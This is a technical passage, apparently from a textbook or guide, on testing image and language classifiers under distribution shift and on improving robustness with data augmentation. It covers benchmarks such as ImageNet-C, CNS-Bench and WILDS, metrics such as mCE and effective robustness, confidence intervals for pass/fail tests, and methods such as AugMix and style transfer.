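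Part of the new set's extra difficulty came from measurement error. The replica's makers matched the two sets on selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that an image shows its category. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traces a bias in this matching to the fact that the share can only be estimated. An image that nine out of ten workers accepted might be accepted by only seven in ten if many more were asked. If the new pool contains more such doubtful images than the old one did, matching on the measured share still leaves the new set harder. The drop of 11 to 14 points is therefore good evidence that scores depend on the details of data cleaning, but weaker evidence of how much accuracy a model loses on new photographs of the same kind.

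### Synthetic corruptions

Altered images are easy to produce, and the tester already knows their labels. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created the ImageNet-C benchmark by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression.

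Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of a reference model, AlexNet, an early neural network. For a corruption c and severities s from 1 to 5, a model's corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c),

where E is the error rate. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. Suppose a model's error rates under fog are 30%, 35%, 45%, 55% and 70%, which add up to 235, and AlexNet's add up to 350. The corruption error for fog is 235/350, or 67%.

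A model can have a low mCE because it is accurate on all images, clean or corrupted. The relative version first subtracts each model's error on clean images from its error at every severity. If the clean errors in the fog example are 24% for the model and 44% for AlexNet, the relative corruption error is (235 − 120)/(350 − 220), or 88%. The model is much more accurate than AlexNet in fog, but fog raises its error almost as much. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in real models. ResNet-50, which is newer and more accurate than AlexNet, had an mCE of 76.7%, but relative scores had barely improved since AlexNet.

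The mCE is useful for comparing published models. A builder whose requirement sets a tolerance in percentage points needs the separate error rates, since a ratio to AlexNet has no meaning for users. The average also hides large differences between corruptions. ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet under changes in brightness and 89% as many under frosted-glass blur.

Hendrycks and Dietterich advise against training on the corruptions in the test, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions it has not seen. A builder who knows that fog will occur has good reason to train on fog, but the fog score then no longer indicates how well the model will handle smoke. None of these scores indicates how well the model would withstand an attacker.

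Testers should store the altered images as well as the code that made them, because a re-evaluation has to repeat the original test. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* covers 28 tools, only five of which were still active in January 2026. The median time until a project became inactive was about 3.4 years.

### Continuous severity

Five fixed severity levels can miss the point at which a model starts to fail. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to produce the same scene with gradually increasing snow, fog or other changes. For each object category and type of change, they train a small add-on to the generator whose strength they can set to any value. They switch it on only in the later steps of generation, after the image's layout has formed, so the object stays roughly the same while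 the weather or style changes. The benchmark covers 14 such changes.

The failure point of a classifier f on an image of category c is the lowest strength at which it gives a wrong answer:

s* = min{S : f(X(S)) ≠ c},

where X(S) is the image at strength S. A histogram of the failure points shows whether a classifier gets slowly worse or holds up well and then collapses. This helps a builder set the range in a requirement. If most failures occur beyond a certain depth of snow, the fallback should start before that depth. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking changed with both the type of change and its strength.

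When an image generator applies a strong change, such as heavy snow, it may remove the object, and the classifier is then not at fault for getting the image wrong. Dünkel and colleagues built a filter that removes 88% of such images and wrongly discards 12% of the good ones. An older filter, which only checked whether an image matched a text description, discarded 36% of the good ones. Many of these were hard images, so the classifiers looked more robust than they were. Generated images also differ from photographs even before snow is added. A fair test therefore measures the drop in accuracy from generated images without snow to generated images with it, and a sample of real snow photographs is still necessary to check that the result carries over.

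### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test checks the relation between two outputs, so the tester does not need to know the correct answer for either. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought this idea from software engineering to language models with a method called CheckList. It has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses many simple examples with known answers, such as "I didn't love the food." The tester writes a template with slots for the negation, the verb and the object, and a program fills it in.
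- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as a typo or a different place name, and counts how often the answer changes.
- A directional test makes a change with a known effect. For example, if two questions about England are duplicates, replacing "England" with "Turkey" in one of them should make the model answer that they are not.

Invariance and directional tests work on unlabelled text, so a company can run them on recent messages. Google's commercial sentiment model changed its answer for 20.8% of the tweets in which Ribeiro and colleagues swapped a place name. A research model with 94.8% accuracy on a standard test set was wrong on 54.8% of examples like "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." These models date from 2019, so the figures are out of date, but the method is still in use, and the 2025 ISO/IEC draft includes several examples from it. In a user study,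 practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not.

An invariance test counts an answer that changes from wrong to right as a failure, so its failure rate does not measure the drop in performance. If 6% of answers change from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, the failure rate is 8%, but accuracy falls by only 4 points.

### Effective robustness

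Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use effective robustness to separate gains in robustness from gains in general accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ is accuracy under shift. The function β gives the expected acc₂ for each value of acc₁. Taori and colleagues found β by plotting acc₂ against acc₁ for many models without special robustness training and fitting a line.

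Recht and colleagues published such a line for ImageNet-V2: β(x) = 1.11x − 20.2, in percent. The table applies it to three invented models.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Drop | Predicted accuracy under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0 | 71.0 | 9.0 | 68.6 | +2.4 |
| B | 80.0 | 68.0 | 12.0 | 68.6 | −0.6 |
| C | 60.0 | 47.4 | 12.6 | 46.4 | +1.0 |

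Weak models usually lose more accuracy on this shift. Model C loses more than model B, but less than a typical model of its level. It is still the worst of the three to use. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is accuracy under shift with the new training method minus accuracy under shift without it. A useful method should improve both measures. Training on adversarial examples, for instance, raised effective robustness on a set of video frames by 6.7 points on average, but it made the models less accurate on those frames, with a relative robustness of −8.5 points.

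This straight line cannot hold over the whole range, because it predicts a negative accuracy for any model that scores below about 18%. Taori and colleagues fit the line on a logit scale, which replaces each accuracy p with log(p/(1 − p)) and so keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%.

Effective robustness is useful for comparing training methods, but a requirement should not use it as a pass mark, because users care about the accuracy they get. Calculating it also requires a line fitted to baseline models, and a builder with private data has no published line to use. Training the same network on different fractions of the data may provide one, because such models often fall on the same line as other models.

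### From synthetic to natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones and 86 that developers had tried to make more robust, for example by training on altered or adversarial images. Some conditions were synthetic, such as noise, blur and adversarial changes. Others used unmodified images, including ImageNet-V2, photographs of household objects in unusual scenes, and neighbouring video frames.

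Many models had high effective robustness on the synthetic shifts, but this often did not carry over to the natural ones. Among the non-standard models, the correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNet-V2 was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The correlation between effective robustness on adversarial changes and on ImageNet-V2 was −0.05. Training on much larger and more varied datasets helped most consistently, but the gains on ImageNet-V2 were about 1 to 2 points of effective robustness, and one model trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

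This result concerns averages over many corruptions. Taori and colleagues found that some individual corruptions, such as blur and brightness, predicted robustness to new datasets better than others, although training on them did not produce much of it. There were exceptions, such as a combination of image-altering methods that gained 11.2 points of effective robustness on a test set of sculptures, paintings and other renditions. A synthetic test is therefore good evidence about the corruption it contains, so a factory that expects blur should test on blur, but it is poor evidence about how a model will perform at a new hospital.

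#### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same kind of linear relationship under more kinds of shift. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's ordinary accuracy against its accuracy under shift. For many shifts, including satellite images from later years, the points fell almost exactly on a line. For ImageNet-V2 the fit had an R² of 0.996, where 1 is perfect. Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the number of training examples moved a model along the line but not off it.

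They also offer a simple mathematical model in which such a line appears. Take two equally common classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. The inputs of each class scatter around a centre yμ, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ is correct with probability Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift multiply μ by α and σ by γ. The number inside Φ changes by the factor α/γ for every classifier, so

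Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁).

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, accuracy falls from 95% to 87.5%, or from 90% to 81.5%. The centres may also move in a random direction. This has little effect on accuracy when the inputs have many dimensions, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to any weights chosen beforehand.

Under the same model, the linear relationship should weaken when the direction of the shift is not random, as in an attack, or when the shift adds noise that doesn't match the natural variation in the data. Miller and colleagues tested the second case on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. R² was 0.44 with equal, independent noise on every pixel, and 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images.

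The tissue images from WILDS were the most worrying exception. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Their ordinary scores would therefore give a hospital almost no help in choosing between them. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the training data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features, the relation can reverse, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse under shift.

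#### What newer work adds

Most of the models in the Taori and Miller experiments are small by current standards. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested 3,000 versions of the vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on eight shifted datasets. It found that ordinary accuracy was not a very good guide to accuracy under shift. However, the versions differed by only 1.39 points in ordinary accuracy on average, and by 3.80 points under shift. Small changes can easily reorder models this close together, so the result does not refute the linear relationship between the two accuracies across weak and strong models. But ordinary accuracy helps least when builders choose among a few good candidates with similar scores, as they usually do. That choice can matter, since the versions' accuracies spanned 11.85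 points on one shift.

The changing rankings in CNS-Bench support the older finding that no single synthetic score measures robustness in general. These results justify testing every serious candidate on the shift specified in the requirement.

### A pass or fail decision on 2,000 image pairs

In a hypothetical recycling plant, a camera sorts packaging by material. The requirement allows accuracy to fall by at most 5 percentage points when the lamps are dim. The tester photographs the same 2,000 items under normal and dim light. Accuracy is 95% under normal light and 91% under dim light.

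| | Right in dim light | Wrong in dim light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in normal light | 1,780 | 120 | 1,900 |
| Wrong in normal light | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 1,820 | 180 | 2,000 |

Only the pairs with different results affect the drop in accuracy. In b = 120 of the n = 2,000 pairs, the camera is right only in normal light, and in c = 40 it is right only in dim light. The drop is (b − c)/n = 80/2,000, or 4 percentage points.

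Another 2,000 items would give a slightly different figure. Each pair contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the drop, and the standard error of the average is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(160 − 3.2) / 2,000 ≈ 0.63 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 2.8 to 5.2 points. A true drop of slightly more than 5 points is compatible with these data, so the tester has not yet shown whether the camera meets the requirement. The camera would have passed with a tolerance of 6 points and failed with a tolerance of 2.

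The camera would pass under ISO/IEC's 2025 draft, because the draft's rule compares the measured drop with the threshold without allowing for sampling error. A bad system is thus more likely to pass by luck in a small test than in a large one. A requirement should therefore specify a confidence level and state that the whole confidence interval for the drop must lie below the threshold.

A camera whose true drop is 4 points needs about 6,200 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing. About 3,000 pairs would bring the top of the interval down to 5 points if the measured drop stayed at exactly 4, but a new sample will not give exactly 4. The tester should fix the number of pairs in advance, because adding pairs until the interval happens to fall below 5 points makes it easier for a bad camera to pass.

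A paired test needs fewer items for the same precision. With 2,000 items in normal light and a different 2,000 in dim light, the same accuracies would give a wider interval, from 2.4 to 5.6 points, because some of the difference could come from the items. Tests on held-out hospitals can rarely use pairs, since different patients go to different hospitals. ISO/IEC accepts both designs and calls them instance-level and set-level contrastive data.

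The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of items. If the tester used a single dim lamp, the interval does not show how much the drop varies between lamps. It also assumes that the items are independent. Twenty photographs of each of 100 bottles would make 2,000 pairs too, but would provide much less information.

### How tests mislead

A random split of the data is the most common reason a test misses a shift. If a team shuffles images from five hospitals before splitting them, every hospital appears in both the training and the test data. The score then measures performance on new images from known hospitals. In WILDS, a model that predicts the properties of molecules had an average precision of 34.4% after a random split and 27.2% when the test molecules had chemical structures absent from training. The remedy is to split the data by hospital, device or period, whichever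 will be new in use, and to keep all images of one patient on the same side of the split.

Information from the test set can also leak through data preparation. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) warn in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* against filling in missing values or selecting features before splitting the data, because the model then benefits indirectly from the test set.

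Tuning on the shifted test set has a similar effect. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 91% under shift, and picks the one that does best on 2,000 shifted test images. If the versions make unrelated errors, the chosen version will score about 92.2% by luck. Those 1.2 points are about a quarter of a 5-point tolerance. Recht and colleagues found little harm from years of tuning on ImageNet, but its test set is large, whereas a builder's shifted test set is often small and comes from a few sites.

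The solution is to tune the model using a separate validation set that has its own shift. In the wildlife data, the training, validation and test photographs all come from different cameras. Koh and colleagues found that choosing models on such a validation set gave equal or better results under shift than choosing them on ordinary data. They note that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the opposite on another benchmark with fewer, less similar domains, such as cartoons and photographs. A shifted validation set probably helps only if its shift resembles the one in the test set.

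A model's average accuracy can hide much lower accuracy on some groups of inputs. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues grouped comments by whether they were toxic and which demographic identity they mentioned. A classifier for toxic comments was right 92.2% of the time on average, but only 56.0% of the time in the worst group.

A model can score low on one group for reasons other than distribution shift. Koh and colleagues studied a model that predicted whether people stopped by the New York police were carrying a weapon, and its accuracy differed greatly by race and location. Training separate models for the groups with the worst results did not reduce the differences. They suspect that the data on those groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing. If so, collecting more of the same data will not help.

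Finally, separate tests can miss combined effects, so the ring camera's requirement has a row for them. In the satellite data, a standard model did about equally well in all regions on images from the training years, but its performance differed widely between regions on images from later years. A test on later years that reported only the average would have missed this problem, as would a test by region that used only images from the training years. Shifts do not always compound, and only a combined test can show whether they do. In the product reviews, the differences between users were about the same whether or not the users were new.

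## Using data augmentation

When a test shows that a model loses too much accuracy under a perturbation, its developers can train it on examples of that perturbation. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of examples, or on generated ones, to make the model less sensitive to such changes. For images, a program typically rotates, crops, darkens or blurs each training image in a new random way every time the training algorithm uses it. The copies usually keep the labels of the originals, so nobody has to collect or label new data. The main limits are that a model often gains less accuracy under perturbations that look unlike the training alterations, and that some alterations make the original label wrong.

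### Why altered copies help

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the original examples. With augmentation, the training algorithm minimises

E[L(f(a(x)), y)],

where f is the model, x an example with label y, L the loss function and a an alteration drawn at random. E denotes the average over examples and alterations. The formula pairs the altered input a(x) with the original label y, so it assumes that the alteration leaves the right answer unchanged. A stability requirement rests on the same assumption.

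Data augmentation adds altered copies of each training example, so the model also trains on inputs close to that example. Without these copies, training controls the model's output only at the examples themselves, and a network can fit them all while its output changes abruptly a short distance away.

Training on the copies also discourages a model from relying on any feature that the alteration destroys. The pneumonia model, for example, relied on hooks at the edges of X-ray images. Random cropping would remove the hooks from many copies, and a model that relied on them would get those copies wrong. Signs of disease in the lungs would survive a careful crop, so training would push the model towards using them. Random changes in brightness would not have this effect, because they leave the hooks visible.

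Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, offer a mathematical account of the first effect. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the model's parameters θ hardly raise the loss. A small change δ to the input can have the same effect on the output as some small change Δ to the parameters:

f(x + δ; θ) = f(x; θ + Δ).

If a model has low loss on all inputs near its training examples, its loss also stays low under any small change to its parameters, so the minimum is flat. This argument applies only if the augmentation can produce every input within some distance γ of the original.

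From this, Yoo and Yoon derive an upper limit on the error under distribution shift. It is the sum of the loss on the augmented training data, half of a measure of the difference between the training and deployment distributions, and a term that shrinks as γ grows. Augmentation does not reduce the second term, so the limit guarantees little when the deployment data are very different from the training data.

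### AugMix

A long chain of alterations produces varied images but can distort them beyond recognition. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, reduce this problem by mixing several short chains with one another and with the original image. For each training image x, the method works as follows:

1. Draw three chains, each made of one to three random operations. An operation might rotate the image, shift it sideways or reduce its number of colour levels, and its strength is usually random too.
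2. Apply each chain to x separately, which gives three altered images.
3. Draw three random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, and combine the altered images pixel by pixel: x_aug = w₁·chain₁(x) + w₂·chain₂(x) + w₃·chain₃(x).
4. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1 and blend the result with the original: x_augmix = m·x + (1 − m)·x_aug.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 to get a second augmented image.
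6. Run the model on the original and both augmented images, and compute the loss.

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and m is 0.4. The final image is then 40% original, 30% first chain, 18% second chain and 12% third chain.

The loss has two parts:

L(p_orig, y) + λ·JS(p_orig; p₁; p₂).

Here p_orig, p₁ and p₂ are the class probabilities that the model gives for the three images. The first part is the ordinary loss on the original image. The second is a consistency loss, which penalises differences between the three predictions, and λ sets its weight. JS stands for the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

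JS = ⅓ (KL[p_orig ‖ M] + KL[p₁ ‖ M] + KL[p₂ ‖ M]),

where M is the average of the three predictions. KL[p ‖ M], the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of p(c)·log(p(c)/M(c)) over all classes c, and it is zero when p and M are equal. For example, let the ring camera's model give a probability of 0.9 for "reject" on the original image and 0.8 and 0.4 on the two copies. JS is then about 0.11. If the last probability were 0.85 instead of 0.4, JS would be only 0.007.

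The label y appears only in the first part of the loss, so AugMix never pairs an altered image with a label directly. It still relies on alterations preserving the label, because a copy that shows a different object should not get the same prediction as the original.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the components separately on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the corruptions of ImageNet-C to the small images of CIFAR-10.

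| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 |
| One random chain per image | 17.0 |
| One random chain and the consistency loss | 14.7 |
| Mixed chains without the consistency loss | 13.1 |
| Full AugMix | 11.2 |

Random variety alone accounts for 9.9 of the 15.7 points gained, mixing adds 3.9, and the consistency loss adds 1.9. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mean corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4%. It also lowered the error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%.

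Hendrycks and colleagues kept the test fair by removing every augmentation that overlapped with the benchmark's corruptions, such as changes in brightness and contrast. A developer who expects a system to work in dim light should add brightness changes back to the training augmentations.

### Other ways to alter or create images

RandAugment uses a similar set of operations and applies several in a row, without mixing or a consistency loss. The developer tunes one strength setting that applies to every operation. TrivialAugment picks its alterations at random and needs no tuning. PixMix mixes training images with fractals and with patterns generated by a neural network, which adds complex structure that rotations and colour changes cannot.

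Style transfer gives a photograph the textures and colours of another picture, often a painting. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, use a version with this formula:

AdaIN(c, s) = σ(s)·(c − μ(c))/σ(c) + μ(s).

Here c and s are the features that a neural network computes from the photograph and the painting, and μ and σ are their mean and standard deviation in each channel. The formula replaces the photograph's mean and standard deviation with the painting's, and a second network turns the result back into an image. The new image keeps most of the object shapes but loses the original textures, so the classifier has to rely more on shape. This would be a poor choice for a system that needs texture, such as one that tells oak from pine by the grain.

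An image generator can make changes that no filter can, such as adding a new pose or background. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) distinguishes between editing existing images and generating new ones from captions, class labels or the originals. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) warns that generated images often contain artefacts and differ in distribution from real data, and that using them indiscriminately can make a model worse.

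### Comparing the methods

Yoo and Yoon trained models with five augmentation methods and tested them under several kinds of shift. The first three rows of the table show error rates on corrupted images. The last two show accuracy when the test images have a different style from the training images, such as sketches instead of photographs. DeepAugment distorts images by altering the internal calculations of an image-processing network.

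| Test | Standard | AugMix | RandAugment | PixMix | DeepAugment | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, error (%) | 30.5 | 15.2 | 19.7 | 10.6 | 31.9 | 30.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C, error (%) | 59.1 | 42.6 | 46.6 | 35.1 | 62.3 | 70.9 |
| ImageNet-C, error (%) | 69.4 | 69.3 | 66.9 | 61.5 | 56.7 | 75.5 |
| PACS, accuracy (%) | 79.8 | 82.1 | 83.4 | 79.5 | 64.4 | 83.7 |
| OfficeHome, accuracy (%) | 68.2 | 68.5 | 67.4 | 63.7 | 44.7 | 64.5 |

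No method was best on every test. PixMix had the lowest error on the corrupted CIFAR images but reduced accuracy on both style shifts. Style transfer had the highest accuracy on PACS and the highest error on ImageNet-C. None of the methods gave useful protection against deliberate attacks, and every augmented model had an error rate above 99% under the stronger of the two attacks.

These results support the flat-minima theory only in part. Yoo and Yoon measured how often each method produces copies very close to the original. On CIFAR, DeepAugment and style transfer almost never do, and neither helped noticeably against corruptions. On ImageNet, DeepAugment produces close copies, and it had the lowest error. But AugMix produces many more close copies than PixMix and still had a higher error in all three corruption tests. Style transfer also improved accuracy on PACS, although it produced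 hardly any close copies. The theory seems to explain the effect of small changes to an image better than the effect of a change of style.

#### Stylised synthetic images

Siedel and colleagues combined generated images, style transfer and TrivialAugment. They mixed a million images from a diffusion model with the original training images, and gave some of both the style of randomly chosen paintings. The table shows accuracy on clean and corrupted images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small images, and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

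| Training | CIFAR-100, clean (%) | CIFAR-100, corrupted (%) | TinyImageNet, clean (%) | TinyImageNet, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.4 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 24.6 |
| Generated images | 80.3 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 33.7 |
| Style transfer | 78.9 | 62.3 | 64.2 | 34.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9 | 65.9 | 68.0 | 39.4 |
| Style transfer and TrivialAugment | 82.1 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 44.4 |
| All three | 82.4 | 71.6 | 73.1 | 48.0 |

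TrivialAugment alone provided 17 of the 23 points gained on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Generated images added little there once the other two methods were applied. They helped more on TinyImageNet, perhaps because the generator was trained on ImageNet, which is much larger. The figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the best of three training runs.

The combination also slows training. Style transfer made each pass through the training data take 2.6 to 2.7 times as long. A method with AugMix's consistency loss, which runs the model on three versions of every image, took 2.1 to 2.7 times as long.

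Visual quality was a poor predictor of how useful images were for training. Siedel and colleagues measured it by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more similar. On CIFAR-100, the distance was 3.3 for unstylised images and 13.1 when half of them were stylised, yet robustness was highest when about half were stylised. Combining good methods does not always improve results. Adding Mixup and CutMix, which blend or splice two training images and their labels, lowered accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images by 2.5 points.

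Siedel and colleagues also describe a data leak. Their image generator had been trained on the full training data, including the part they later set aside for validation. The generated images therefore resembled the validation images, which inflated validation accuracy and led them to overestimate the best share of generated images. To avoid this leak, teams should split the data before training an image generator.

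### Augmentation under combined shifts

Deployed systems often face several shifts at once, such as a different scanner and older patients at a new hospital. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi et al., 2025) compared 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test sets, using more than 100,000 models.

They created most of the shifts by selecting images according to known attributes. In a dataset of simple shapes, for example, the label is the shape, and the other attributes are its colour, its size and the background colour. The test set contains all combinations equally often, while the training set departs from this in one or more ways:

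- Under a spurious correlation, 99% of the training images link an attribute to the label. Squares are red, ellipses yellow and hearts blue.
- Under low data drift, some values are rare in training. There might be very few red shapes.
- Under an unseen data shift, some values are missing from training. There might be no blue shapes at all.

These three shifts and their combinations gave 33 pairs for each of five datasets, or 165 in total. The other three pairs came from the wildlife, satellite and tumour datasets in WILDS, which have natural shifts.

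The table gives average accuracy under shift for the main groups of methods. All of them used the same small network, ResNet18. In the pretrained columns, the network was trained on ImageNet before it was trained on the task.

| Method | Created shifts, from scratch (%) | Created shifts, pretrained (%) | Natural shifts, from scratch (%) | Natural shifts, pretrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
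| Simple augmentation (four methods, including AugMix and RandAugment) | 69.8 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 68.3 |
| Adversarial or learned changes to images or style | 63.2 | 80.7 | 53.4 | 67.8 |
| Suppressing spurious correlations | 64.7 | 77.8 | 47.9 | 61.5 |
| Giving more weight to difficult groups | 61.6 | 78.5 | 44.3 | 63.3 |
| Penalising features that vary between samples | 60.5 | 81.0 | 47.6 | 63.9 |

Jeon and colleagues conclude that simple augmentations performed best overall, ahead of methods designed specifically for distribution shift. The table supports this in three of its four columns. The exception is natural shifts with models trained from scratch, where simple augmentation lowered scores by 2.7 points on average. With pretraining, it raised them by 6.7 points. Builders should therefore not assume that augmentation helps a network trained from scratch. The highest score on natural shifts,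 70.9%, came from a pretrained vision transformer without any of these methods.

The gains on the created shifts may also overstate how much augmentation helps with larger datasets. The training sets for these shifts had only about 50 to 1,600 images, and altered copies are especially helpful when data are scarce. Augmentation improved accuracy even without a shift, so part of the gain was in general accuracy rather than effective robustness.

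Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, and average accuracy fell as the number of shifts rose. Spurious correlations were the main exception, because they were harder than the other two shifts combined and adding more shifts to them hardly lowered accuracy further. A team that finds a spurious correlation in its data should deal with it first, since other improvements may have little effect until it does. Methods that helped with one shift tended to help with the others too, including shifts they were not designed for.

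### Similar and dissimilar corruptions

A model may score well on a corruption benchmark only because the alterations used in training resembled the test corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) demonstrated this with motion blur in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained models on various alterations other than motion blur. Geometric alterations still reduced the error on blurred images, because overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something like a blur, but colour alterations did not help. AugMix also overlays shifted copies, and motion blur was among the ImageNet-C corruptions on which it improved most, although Hendrycks and colleagues had excluded all blurring operations.

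Mintun and colleagues devised a measure of this similarity. They describe an alteration t by its average effect on the features that a trained network computes:

φ(t) = E[g(t(x)) − g(x)],

where g(x) is the network's last layer of features for an image x. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

d = min ‖φ(a) − φ̄‖,

where φ̄ is the average effect of the corruption and the minimum runs over many alterations a drawn from the augmentation method. They computed this distance for 512 combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

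The formula uses the closest alteration rather than the average because a few similar examples are enough. Mintun and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels very bright or dark. The model's error on noisy images stayed low until almost none of the training images contained the noise. Adding many dissimilar alterations also did little harm as long as a similar one was present. A builder can therefore cover many perturbations in one training run by giving each a small share of the copies.

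To test the methods on unfamiliar corruptions, Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C but equally hard for a model with standard training. Patch Gaussian, in the table, adds noise to a random part of each training image.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Gain (points) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
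| Standard | 58.1 | – | 57.7 | – |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 8.8 | 56.6 | 1.1 |
| Style transfer | 52.4 | 5.7 | 55.8 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 8.9 | 52.4 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 17.1 | 48.3 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar corruptions Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix keeps more than half. Five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline on the dissimilar corruptions, so these were not simply harder. Mintun and colleagues attribute AugMix's better result to the variety of its augmentations, which makes it more likely to produce something close to an unfamiliar corruption.

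Later results mostly agree. Siedel and colleagues combined generated images, style transfer and TrivialAugment, which gained 23 points over standard training on the usual CIFAR-100 corruptions and 15 on the dissimilar ones. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report a partial exception in *Suppress and Diversify*. If the plain ResNet-50 in their comparison is the right baseline, TrivialAugment reduces mean corruption error by 6.4 points on ImageNet-C and 3.9 on ImageNet-C-bar, while AugMix reduces it by 3.9 and 4.6. Yoo and Yoon report an AugMix error of only 1.7% on the CIFAR-10 version of the dissimilar set, where Mintun and colleagues measured 16.0%. The lower figure is hard to believe, because AugMix models usually misclassify about 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

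### Alterations that change the label

An alteration can make an image's label wrong without the training software giving a warning. *IPF-RDA* (2025) notes that an alteration can remove the information that identifies the class and leave a mislabelled or ambiguous copy. Hendrycks and colleagues show a bird whose species appears to change when its colours do. In the ring factory, randomly erasing part of an image could remove the only scratch on a defective ring, and the copy, still labelled defective, would teach the model to reject a perfect ring. Enlarging an image by 10% would turn a permissible scratch of 1.9 mm into one of 2.09 mm, which exceeds the 2 mm limit.

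In *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, Zheng and Teng (2026) conclude from a theoretical analysis that augmenting data that contains wrong labels amplifies uncertainty and can make a model less stable and less accurate on new data. A team should therefore correct obvious labelling errors before augmenting the data.

#### Colour in pathology

Laboratories most often stain tissue samples with haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours the surrounding material pink. Randomly changing the colours of training images can prepare a model for differences in staining between laboratories. But malignant nuclei tend to contain more DNA and absorb more haematoxylin, so colour can also be a sign of cancer.

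Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Beyond Morphology*, measured how much colour alone reveals. They discarded shape and texture, kept only colour statistics such as histograms, and trained simple classifiers on ten tasks. Their best result was a balanced accuracy (the average of the recall for each class) of 89% in separating benign from malignant breast tissue. It is unclear how much of this accuracy reflects biology, because if one hospital supplied most of the malignant samples, the classifier may have recognised that hospital's stain. The results were also erratic. On images from the same collection at a higher magnification, the best classifier reached only 39%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

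However, direct tests support colour augmentation. *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization* (2019) found that it was crucial for the best classification performance on tissue images, and lowered performance by less than 1% on average on test images from the same source as the training data. Light colour changes worked slightly better than strong ones.

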